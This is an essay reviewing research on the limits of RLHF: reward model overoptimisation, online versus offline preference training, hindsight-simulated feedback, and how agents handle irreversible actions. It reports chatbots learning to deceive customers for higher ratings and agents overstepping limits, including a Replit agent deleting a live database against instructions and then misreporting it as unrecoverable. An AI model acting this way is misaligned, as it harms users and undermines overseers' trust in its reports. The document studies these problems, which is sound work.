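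The study shows that people with the same information about what is valuable can make different choices because they understand the question differently. Some of the inconsistency in chatbot ratings may have the same cause, and developers could reduce it by asking more precise questions. The study doesn't show that training improves raters' judgement, since everyone knew the true rewards from the start.

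Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose correcting for bias after people have answered. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a known cognitive bias. Each comparison then gets a weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ sets how much suspected bias is acceptable and k sets how sharply the weight falls beyond that point. The reward model multiplies the gap between the two answers' scores by w before it predicts the person's choice. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. At the lower weight, the reward model predicts something close to 50% whatever the scores are, so the choice has little influence on them.

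The test used questions designed to trigger known biases and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.8% after ordinary training, and 67.6% with the adjusted weights.

Every question had a known correct answer, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its verdicts tended to be backwards. The result also depends heavily on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the model improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, the model improved by at most one point. Much of the judgement that reached the model therefore came from the AI judge rather than the raters.

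Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI model decide which human choices to trust risks being paternalistic. The risk is smallest when raters give evidence about facts, as in these tests. If raters have the authority to decide how a system should behave, giving less weight to choices that an AI judge considers irrational would mean discounting their votes.

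## What goes wrong when the data and the reward model stay fixed?

Training can make poor use of even good judgements. To measure this, researchers need to keep the feedback the same and change how training uses it. Using human raters would be expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage. Most experiments therefore replace them with a large reward model, called the "gold" reward model, and treat its scores as the truth. It always gives the same answer the same score, so if its scores fall during training, careless or inconsistent raters can't be the cause.

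### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" model, InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the higher-scored answer as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. The proxies correspond to the reward model in ordinary RLHF. Finally, they optimised policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

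They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. Both methods led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score rose at first and eventually fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

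- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast true quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's errors drag it down.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.1 in the best-of-n formula. The true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, then falls to 1.6 at d = 8 and to zero at d = 10, where the answers are no better than the starting policy's. These values make the arithmetic easy, but reaching d = 5 would require choosing among about 200 billion answers to each prompt. If b is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers.

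The constant b means something different in the two formulas. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at about d = 2.7, and the gain is back to zero at about d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

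Answer length illustrates why the curves turn down. Suppose the longer answer was better in every comparison that the proxy learned from. The policy then learns to write even longer answers, and the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it stops making them better. None of the comparisons included answers that long, so the proxy could not have learned where the benefit ends.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. Four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training the proxy four times on the same comparisons made no difference, so the limit seems to have been the amount of data rather than the amount of training. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

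The structure explanation predicts this pattern, since a fixed reward model has to score answers unlike any it has learned from. But the experiment doesn't rule out the signal as a cause, because the gold model's comparisons didn't record how much better one answer was than another, and Gao and colleagues did not train a proxy on the gold scores themselves. They also caution that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, in which case overoptimisation against real human judgement could begin sooner than these curves suggest.

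### How far more data helps

Developers can't avoid overoptimisation by doing without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods. Correcting for the length of answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

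Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn at random from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. At best, then, it can pick the best answer among those 2M. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which gives a ceiling of about

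σ · √(2 · log(2M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This assumes that every answer is relevant to every prompt, and the ceiling is lower if only some are. With 600 comparisons, it is about 3.8 standard deviations above the average answer. With 300,000 comparisons, it is about 5.2. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37%.

A policy with KL divergence K has a similar ceiling of σ · √(2K). The lower of the two ceilings applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow roughly in line with log M. A tighter limit on K wastes some of the data, and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

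The test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score rose almost exactly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend held when about a third of the comparisons were randomly reversed, with reversals more likely on close pairs, which fits the idea that random mistakes average out.

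The ceiling may be too pessimistic for real language models. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared, whereas a real reward model can generalise from one answer to similar ones. The experiment also increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so it mainly measured the value of a wider range of prompts.

The structure explanation's most important assumption is that someone chooses all the pairs before learning anything about which answers are good. The slow growth result therefore applies to fixed data. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much better a developer could do by choosing each new batch of comparisons based on the results of the last.

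It is also unclear whether more capable policies exploit a fixed reward model more. Gao and colleagues found about the same overoptimisation in policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this evidence covers only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more. Developers also cannot rely on reward models that reason before giving a score, because the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that better reasoning does not necessarily make them more robust. Reasoning alone is therefore less likely to explain why written assessments worked so well in Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment.

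### Collecting new comparisons

The obvious remedy is to stop before the peak, collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

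With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round that reaches d = 7.4 gains nothing. Four rounds covering the same total distance gain about 5.1, because each one stops well before the proxy's errors outweigh its benefits. The calculation assumes that every round has as much room for improvement as the first, and Gao and colleagues did not expect that assumption to hold for very many rounds.

Anthropic had already tried this remedy with human raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the reward models and policies about once a week. Paid workers talked to the latest policies and compared their answers, and the team trained new models on both the old and new comparisons.

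Bai and colleagues made the updates because reward models seemed unreliable at judging very good answers, which were rare in the original data. To check, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's particular errors.

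Workers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly process, but these had also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test with two policies that each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. The first policy used only original comparisons. The second used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons of answers that an early reward model had selected, and comparisons of answers from the updated policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy.

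This is strong evidence, because real people judged both the training data and the results, and the kind of feedback was the same throughout. However, each policy in this comparison trained once on a fixed dataset, so the benefit came from which answers people had compared. A developer who had those comparisons from the start might not have needed weekly updates, though in practice it takes earlier rounds to produce them.

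Updating didn't make the reward models fully trustworthy. Workers' preference for the new policies grew less than the reward models predicted. The comparisons also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model agreed with workers on 74% of the original comparisons but on only 67% of those from the updated policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team showed workers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data diverse.

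*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated rounds more systematically, using a gold model in place of people and a small policy of 410 million parameters. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high divergence.

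Keeping the comparisons from all the rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But even reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons did much better than first-round reward models, although they had no more data. This agrees with Anthropic's result and suggests that fresh comparisons are more useful than old ones.

The gains from repetition faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four, whatever method Wolf and colleagues used. The starting point also mattered a great deal, and policies did best when every round began again from the original model. When each round continued from the last policy, an overoptimised policy could not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

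This isn't a fair test of Gao and colleagues' prediction, though the result seems to contradict it. The prediction assumes that each round continues from the last and is most favourable when each round stops early, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round for a fixed 6,000 steps, often well past the peak. The result does count against the idea that training should never return to its starting point, because starting again protected the policy from its own earlier mistakes in this experiment.

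Updating the reward model may help even without new comparisons. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, paused training twice to refit the reward model on 2,000 old comparisons with answers similar to the policy's current ones. They tried four ways of choosing these comparisons. After two rounds, the four resulting policies won 53% to 59% of contests against a policy from standard training with 2,000 comparisons. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 75,000 comparisons, two of the four won 55% of contests and the other two won 41%.

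If this holds up, some of the benefit of updating comes from concentrating on the comparisons that matter at each stage. Part of the problem would then come from the fixed reward model, not the fixed data. The evidence is thin, though, because the policy was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and an AI model judged the contests.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

In most experiments on online training, a fixed reward model scores the policy's current answers. That reward model was trained on the same human comparisons that the offline policy trains on directly, so online training adds no human judgement, but it usually works better than offline training.

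*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training on four public datasets labelled by a gold model. The offline policies learned directly from the labelled comparisons. The online policies used the same training objective but learned from new pairs of answers that they generated themselves, ranked by a reward model trained on the same comparisons. Both methods eventually overoptimised, but online training generally gave better answers at any given KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers had tried many more settings for offline training.

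Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the gap.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline data cover too few kinds of answer | Train offline on all the data from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The answers in the offline data are poor | Use answers from a well-trained online policy | Quality stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good answers from bad | Check how accurately each policy ranks pairs of answers | Accuracy did not predict the quality of a policy's own answers |
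| The objective, which contrasts two answers, is at fault | Have the policy imitate the better answer instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

In the random-order test, the offline policy saw the same answers and verdicts as the online policy, but in a random order, and it usually did much worse. Slight shuffling did no harm. A policy therefore seems to learn most from comparisons of answers that it might write at that point in training. Offline training also worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy, which is consistent with this explanation.

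Offline training can also meet its objective while making the better answer less likely. The objective rewards a growing gap between the probabilities of the better and worse answers, so both can fall as long as the worse one falls faster. Tang and colleagues found that the better answers became less likely during training, most sharply when it was offline. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the comparisons may contain no information about them.

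*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that, with a weak KL penalty, an offline model often failed to write its audio settings in the required format. An online model kept to the format because every lapse immediately lowered its reward. The two models were also trained with different algorithms and rewards, so the source of the data may not account for the whole difference.

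### Why does online training help?

The advantage of online training is puzzling if we think of human feedback only as information. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's judgements than the comparisons it learned from, and sampling more answers from the policy doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that online and offline training should end with the same policy under idealised conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of preferences.

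They nevertheless found a gap in their experiments. They trained models to summarise online posts, using the same algorithm and settings for both kinds of training. The online policy won about 10 to 12 percentage points more of its contests, and the gap stayed about the same when they varied the number of comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge well from fewer comparisons than a policy would need to learn to write well directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that fairly simple standard, while offline training has to search among all policies.

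They tested this by making summaries about as hard to judge as to write. When the summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. Online training made no difference when the reward measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with one particular human summary. To score summaries this way, the reward model would in effect have to contain the human summary, and a policy that contained it could copy it.

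These results match what their account predicts, but they don't rule out other explanations. A policy writing two-word summaries also has much less room to drift into unfamiliar text, which would reduce the gap if drift were the cause. Another of their findings independently supports the account. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best summary almost as well as one the same size as the policy, so judging summaries does seem fairly simple.

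*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a rival explanation, attributing much of the problem to drift, since offline methods fail to keep the policy near its starting point. The KL penalty in an offline objective applies to answers in the dataset, so it does little to control the policy's other answers. The paper proposes reweighting the old data to imitate training on the policy's current answers. Swamy and colleagues accept that drift contributes, but point out that adding a penalty based on the policy's own answers does not fully close the gap.

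*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses data coverage to explain mathematically why online training helps. An offline learner can use only the information in its original dataset. An online learner improves a little with each batch, so its next answers are closer to the best ones and comparisons between them are more informative. The proof assumes new, accurate feedback on every batch, so it helps explain the success of Anthropic's weekly updates, but not why online training helps when a fixed reward model provides all the feedback.

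More recent evidence favours Swamy and colleagues' emphasis on the reward model. In controlled experiments, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) traces much of the gap between offline and iterative alignment to having a separate model of people's preferences. Using that model's predictions in offline training narrowed the gap with much less computation. If a fixed reward model can close part of the gap on fixed data, that part can't be due to a lack of updates.

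*Humanline* (2025) describes online training as slower, less stable and more expensive than offline training, but with a higher performance ceiling. Developers may not need to train fully online. The method in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) outperformed standard online methods with 58% as many new samples, by choosing when they were worth collecting. Online training also limits a policy to learning from the answers it writes, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If the policy never writes an excellent answer, online comparisons will not reveal that one exists.

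### Changing the signal and the updates together

Wolf et al. and Tang et al. used comparisons in every condition, so their results can't show whether richer feedback would reduce the need for updates. In their story-writing experiment, Ye and Benton instead updated every reward model regularly and varied the feedback. Written assessments worked far better than bare scores.

The benefit of critiques can't be compared with the gains from fresh data, because the experiments used different models, tasks and measures of success. A direct test would need four groups, using either comparisons or critiques in either one round of feedback or several, with the same total rater time for each group. If critiques helped as much with several rounds as with one, they would provide something that updates cannot. If their advantage shrank, critiques and updates would both partly correct the reward model's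 misjudgement of unfamiliar answers. Adding updates to Metz and colleagues' simulations would be an inexpensive first step.

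## Does it matter that neither rater nor model meets the consequences?

New comparisons can keep a reward model up to date with the policy, but raters still judge each answer before anyone has acted on it. The policy doesn't face the consequences either, because each episode ends once its answer has a score. A developer could tell raters how things turned out without changing the rest of training. Giving the model a stake in the outcome would be a much larger change, and it is less clear that it would help.

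### Approval before the outcome

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for an 8K television, and the shop has none. If the chatbot admits this, she leaves with nothing and may rate the conversation as mediocre. If it claims that one of the sets is 8K, she leaves happy and only finds out the truth at home, so a rating collected at the end of the conversation would be higher for the lie.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a problem of prediction. A rater who doesn't know the outcome scores an answer by the outcome she expects, and the answer itself influences that expectation. The model can therefore raise its score either by improving the outcome or by making her more optimistic about it. If she scores the answer after learning what happened, false optimism no longer raises the score. Giving raters more time or expertise would not fully solve this, because some of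 the relevant facts don't exist yet when they score the answer.

A rater could judge advice about a television after a short wait, but would need to wait longer to judge advice about a career, because its consequences take longer to arrive. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is a number below 1. After N steps, the consequences still to come can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the full range of possible outcomes. After 50 steps, that limit is less than 0.5% if γ is 0.9, but 60% if γ is 0.99.

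### Feedback after simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people act on bad advice can harm them. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead uses a language model to predict what a customer would do after a conversation and what would result. The rater sees this prediction before judging.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping chatbots. Each customer needed one feature and had three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see the products' features, so the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the needed feature. Otherwise, it scored the lowest price of any product with that feature divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. For example, if a customer needed 8K and two of the televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other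 scored 0.77.

No people took part in the training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B model simulated the customers and the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations. It made its choices either straight after the conversations or after seeing whether each purchase met the customer's need.

A small Llama 2 chatbot trained by reinforcement learning on immediate verdicts received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average purchase was worth −0.71. At least 71% of customers therefore bought something without the feature they needed. When the verdicts were given after the simulated outcome, the average value rose to 0.18. Direct preference optimisation showed the same pattern, with −0.51 for immediate verdicts and 0.18 for later ones. Reinforcement learning had the worse result with immediate verdicts, probably because it optimised the wrong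 target more effectively. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or advised on courses also became more pleasing and less useful when trained on immediate verdicts.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to use two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot, one trained on each kind of verdict. Each person used one version in an imaginary shopping scenario and rated the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

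| Measure | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a developer could not have used those ratings to decide which one to release. Although the participants had no money at stake, learning the outcome was enough to lower the first chatbot's rating by more than a point. The study used only ten scenarios, however, so it is better evidence of how people react to these chatbots than of how often the problem arises.

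The difference between the two chatbots came from what the rater knew. Both chatbots learned from plain comparisons, so the results do not support the view that comparisons are too poor a format. Outdated data and a lack of lasting consequences cannot explain the difference either, because they were the same for both. The results fit the explanation that human judgements are poor, although here the rater lacked knowledge because of when the developer asked.

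Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Question-answering accuracy on HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate verdicts and 58% after training on later ones. Flattery changed less. The scores, in the same order, were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 on a scale measuring how far a model's answers shift to suit the user's preferences.

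### How much depends on the simulator?

Replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model lowered the average purchase value only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is only partly reassuring, because the outcomes were unusually easy to simulate. The product data already included whether a television had 8K, but no such data exists on whether a job will suit someone.

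Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator's mistakes are less dangerous than a rater's, because the simulator can predict outcomes without reading the conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can make those predictions more optimistic. But the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicted that extended warranties would pay off, the chatbot would learn to sell them.

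The simulated rater was a reasonable substitute for people in this setting. When 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, the majority agreed with the model's choice every time. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and agreement on all ten would not be very surprising even if the true rate of agreement were only 75%.

Learning what happened also doesn't reveal what would have happened otherwise. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three on offer had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the rater had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 0.81 on the study's measure, and a better answer would have led to a score of 1. Giving the rater information about all three products would fix this in a simulation,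 but in real life people rarely find out about the options they turned down.

### Asking again two days later

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* describes a way to collect later judgements from people's own lives. Its browser extension, BITE, asks a user to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then checks for an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation. If someone asked for travel ideas, a booking confirmation could prompt the extension to show the old conversation and ask for a new rating. Users decide each time whether to share their browsing history from between the two ratings.

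Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell, as did 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings that changed. One participant emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description of it, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

The study's contribution is mainly methodological. The researchers call their findings exploratory, and they did not train a model on the later ratings. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not have been after a standard correction for testing five qualities. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, but this result was not significant, probably because the changes came from only a few people.

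It is also unclear how many of the rating changes were related to outcomes. A matching email doesn't prove that the user acted on the advice, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. People who construct their preferences when asked might change a rating after two days regardless of what had happened. If most of the original ratings were high, random changes would also mostly lower them. Asking some users to rate again at a random time, with no related event, would show how much of the drop comes from asking twice.

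### Does judgement need something at stake?

RLHS improved a chatbot's advice without making the chatbot face the consequences. Some philosophers would reply that good advice is not the same as judgement. In a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland argued that thoughts can be about the world only if the world can show them to be wrong. Scientists test their theories against observations that might contradict them, and they have to care about such conflicts; someone who "didn't give a damn" could not be a scientist. Haugeland thought this capacity to take responsibility was the essence of being human, and he was confident that computers could not have it.

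Brian Cantwell Smith's 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* develops a similar idea, distinguishing reckoning from judgement. In the passages quoted in Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a system reckons when it manipulates representations without understanding what they represent. A system with judgement knows the difference between appearance and reality, and defers to reality when the two conflict.

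Smith's example is a computer that copies a file to the USB stick in its slot. If someone swaps the stick just beforehand, the computer copies the file to the wrong one, because it can't distinguish a particular stick from "the stick currently in the slot". RLHF has a comparable weakness. The policy learns to write answers that score highly with the reward model, and training does not reward it for distinguishing good answers from others that also score highly.

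Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and friend of Smith's, applies the distinction to chatbots in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She thinks they have no self for which anything could be at stake. Liu applies a similar idea to RLHF, objecting that language cannot convey the capacity to bear consequences.

Together, these claims suggest an argument with three premises:

1. A system has judgement only if it cares whether it is right about the world.
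2. It can care only if something is at stake for it.
3. Nothing is at stake for a model trained with RLHF.

If all three claims are true, RLHF cannot give a model judgement. Whether we can test the first claim depends on what judgement means. In Smith's sense, the claim is true by definition, so we can't use the conclusion to predict how good a model's answers will be. If judgement is the ability to tell better from worse in new cases, we can test whether systems that apparently have nothing at stake have it.

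Haugeland made at least one testable claim. According to Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI*, he held that translating a particular embarrassing story into German requires understanding embarrassment. Current language models translate such stories well, so either they understand embarrassment in the relevant sense or the task does not require it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends the deeper claim that care and responsibility make understanding possible, which a good translation can't refute. Mitchell similarly counts AI systems' gold medals in mathematics competitions and their fluent conversation as reckoning. But if every success counts as reckoning, the distinction is little help in predicting where a model will fail.

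The second premise is doubtful even for people. Courts try to choose judges who have nothing to gain or lose from a case, and Smith himself calls judgement "dispassionate". A good judge does seem to care about justice, as a defender could answer, but that is different from suffering when a verdict is wrong. The argument shows that training must have lasting bad consequences for the model only if good judgement requires such suffering.

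The third premise is partly a question of fact. Although the environment resets after each episode, the episode has some lasting effect on the model because it changes the model's parameters. Later training could remove that effect. Nobody knows how to test whether it matters to the model.

A stake may matter for a different reason, which is accountability. Philosophy Now's book review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* points out that someone must have a stake in an outcome to be ethically and legally accountable for a decision about it. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible for important decisions. It doesn't show that the person will decide better than a model, since people with a lot to lose still make bad decisions.

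### What experts learn from

Haugeland's example of science suggests that what matters is finding out when you are wrong, not whether the mistake is permanent, since a scientist can usually repeat a failed experiment. Research on human expertise also suggests this.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published a paper on when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement, and Klein for studying the successful intuitions of people such as fire commanders. They agreed that the environment has to be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and that the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those cues. Chess players and firefighters usually meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events usually don't, however confident they feel.

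Neither condition requires mistakes to be permanent. Seeing outcomes is not enough either. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by not washing his hands between patients, so he learned the wrong lesson from the outcomes he saw. Similarly, when a chatbot earns high ratings by making customers optimistic, it has caused the ratings that count as evidence of its success.

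These conditions suggest that in RLHF the policy is better placed than the rater to become an expert. The policy receives a quick, clear score for every answer, so it can become very good at winning approval. Raters seldom find out whether the advice they approved worked, so thousands of comparisons may not make them better at recognising advice that will work. Developers could show raters what happened after some of their verdicts, which might improve their later ones even if the outcomes never entered the training data.

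### Practice that starts again

AI systems can become extremely skilled without facing lasting consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs of the time. Each game started from the same opening position, whatever had happened in the last one. Pilots also practise engine failures in simulators, where a crash does no harm, and an experienced airline pilot can learn to fly a new type of aircraft almost entirely in a simulator. Such practice works largely because the learner can start again after mistakes that would otherwise be too damaging.

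These examples show that people and machines can learn difficult skills, including how to avoid disasters, from episodes that can be reset. They don't completely refute the argument from stakes. Pilots already want to stay alive when they enter the simulator, and the rules of chess define what counts as winning, while an assistant that gives career advice has no such rule.

A reset becomes a problem when it hides a loss. Suppose an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files) can save 1 point of effort by skipping a backup, with a 1% chance of losing data worth 200 points. Skipping the backup loses 1 point on average, because it saves 1 point but carries an expected loss of 2. If the episode ends before anyone needs the data, the agent gains a point every time and learns to skip the backup. If the developer checks for lost data before the reset and deducts 200 points when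 any is missing, the agent can learn to make the backup. It will probably need hundreds of attempts, which is acceptable only because the reset undoes each loss.

To find out whether permanence adds anything to a penalty, a developer could train three copies of an agent on the same tasks. The first would receive no penalty for damage that shows up later, the second would receive the penalty and then start afresh, and the third would keep working in the damaged environment. If the second avoided new kinds of damage as well as the third did, the penalty would be what mattered. The third might still have an advantage, because it would meet consequences the developer hadn't thought to penalise.

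### Actions that cannot be taken back

In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues showed that an agent can learn which changes are irreversible without anyone labelling them. Their method trains a model to predict which of two moments from the agent's experience came first. The order is obvious if a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, but not if a door is open in one and shut in the other. When the model predicts the order with high confidence, the change is probably hard to reverse. The method can then discourage such changes while the agent explores, or block actions that would cause them. This helped agents avoid dead ends in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a crate pushed into a corner stays there.

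The agents could restart each puzzle, but this did not stop them from learning what was irreversible within it. *Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that the method compares moments only within a fixed window of time, so it can misjudge changes that take many steps to reverse. It also applies the same threshold for risky actions in every situation. The newer method instead estimates reversibility from the agent's experience and can return the agent to an earlier state. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier for robots and other agents that have to practise with few resets, so they can ask a person to step in when they seem stuck.

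An agent that knows an action is irreversible still has to decide whether to take it. Sending a finished report, for example, is irreversible but usually fine. To decide, the agent also needs some idea of what people would mind losing, and it may depend on human feedback for that.

Language-model agents now send emails, move money and delete files. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that their failures differ in kind from a chatbot's, because a user can notice a wrong answer and ignore it, but may be unable to reverse an action. This slightly overstates the difference, since the participant who emailed colleagues about a repealed policy did not notice the chatbot's mistake and could not unsend the email. But that participant could have checked the answer before sending the email, whereas an agent acts without giving the user that chance.

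*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction asked for an archive copy of one file and then for the permanent deletion of everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did both without asking for confirmation, deleting the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another test, only a lack of funds stopped the same model from transferring $5 million. These cases may reflect too much obedience more than a failure to understand permanence, since the instructions asked for the actions.

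An incident from July 2025 is closer to a misjudgement of what can be undone. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database despite instructions to change nothing. The agent then wrote that the data could not be recovered, but he restored it.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether 13 agents take reversibility into account when the evidence they have seen is incomplete. It kept the task the same and changed only whether the action could be undone. In one condition, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another, three acted 29 to 38 points more often. Some agents are therefore more careful with permanent actions. The others may ignore the difference, or they may already have acted so often that there was little room for an increase. In one condition, 63%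 of the runs in which Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation ended with a message telling the user about another possible match, when it was too late to help.

In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested a stranger kind of irreversible action. An agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever it had read became fixed. Reading the wrong record could therefore rule out the change the agent needed to make. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the older GPT-4o-mini read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

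All but GPT-4o-mini played perfectly when reading had no such effect. After falling into the trap, these three models almost always gave up on the change or said that their attempt would fail, so they could work out the consequence, but only once it was too late. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. They seem to have understood the rule but lacked the habit of checking beforehand.

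The models may lack that habit because reading is harmless in almost everything they learn from, whether or not their training episodes reset. The study didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't identify the cause. DeepSeek Flash, another of the models tested, rarely read the trap record. If it also learned from resettable episodes, as it probably did, resets alone don't explain the other models' mistakes.

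## Can the effects of feedback training be undone, and should they be harder to undo?

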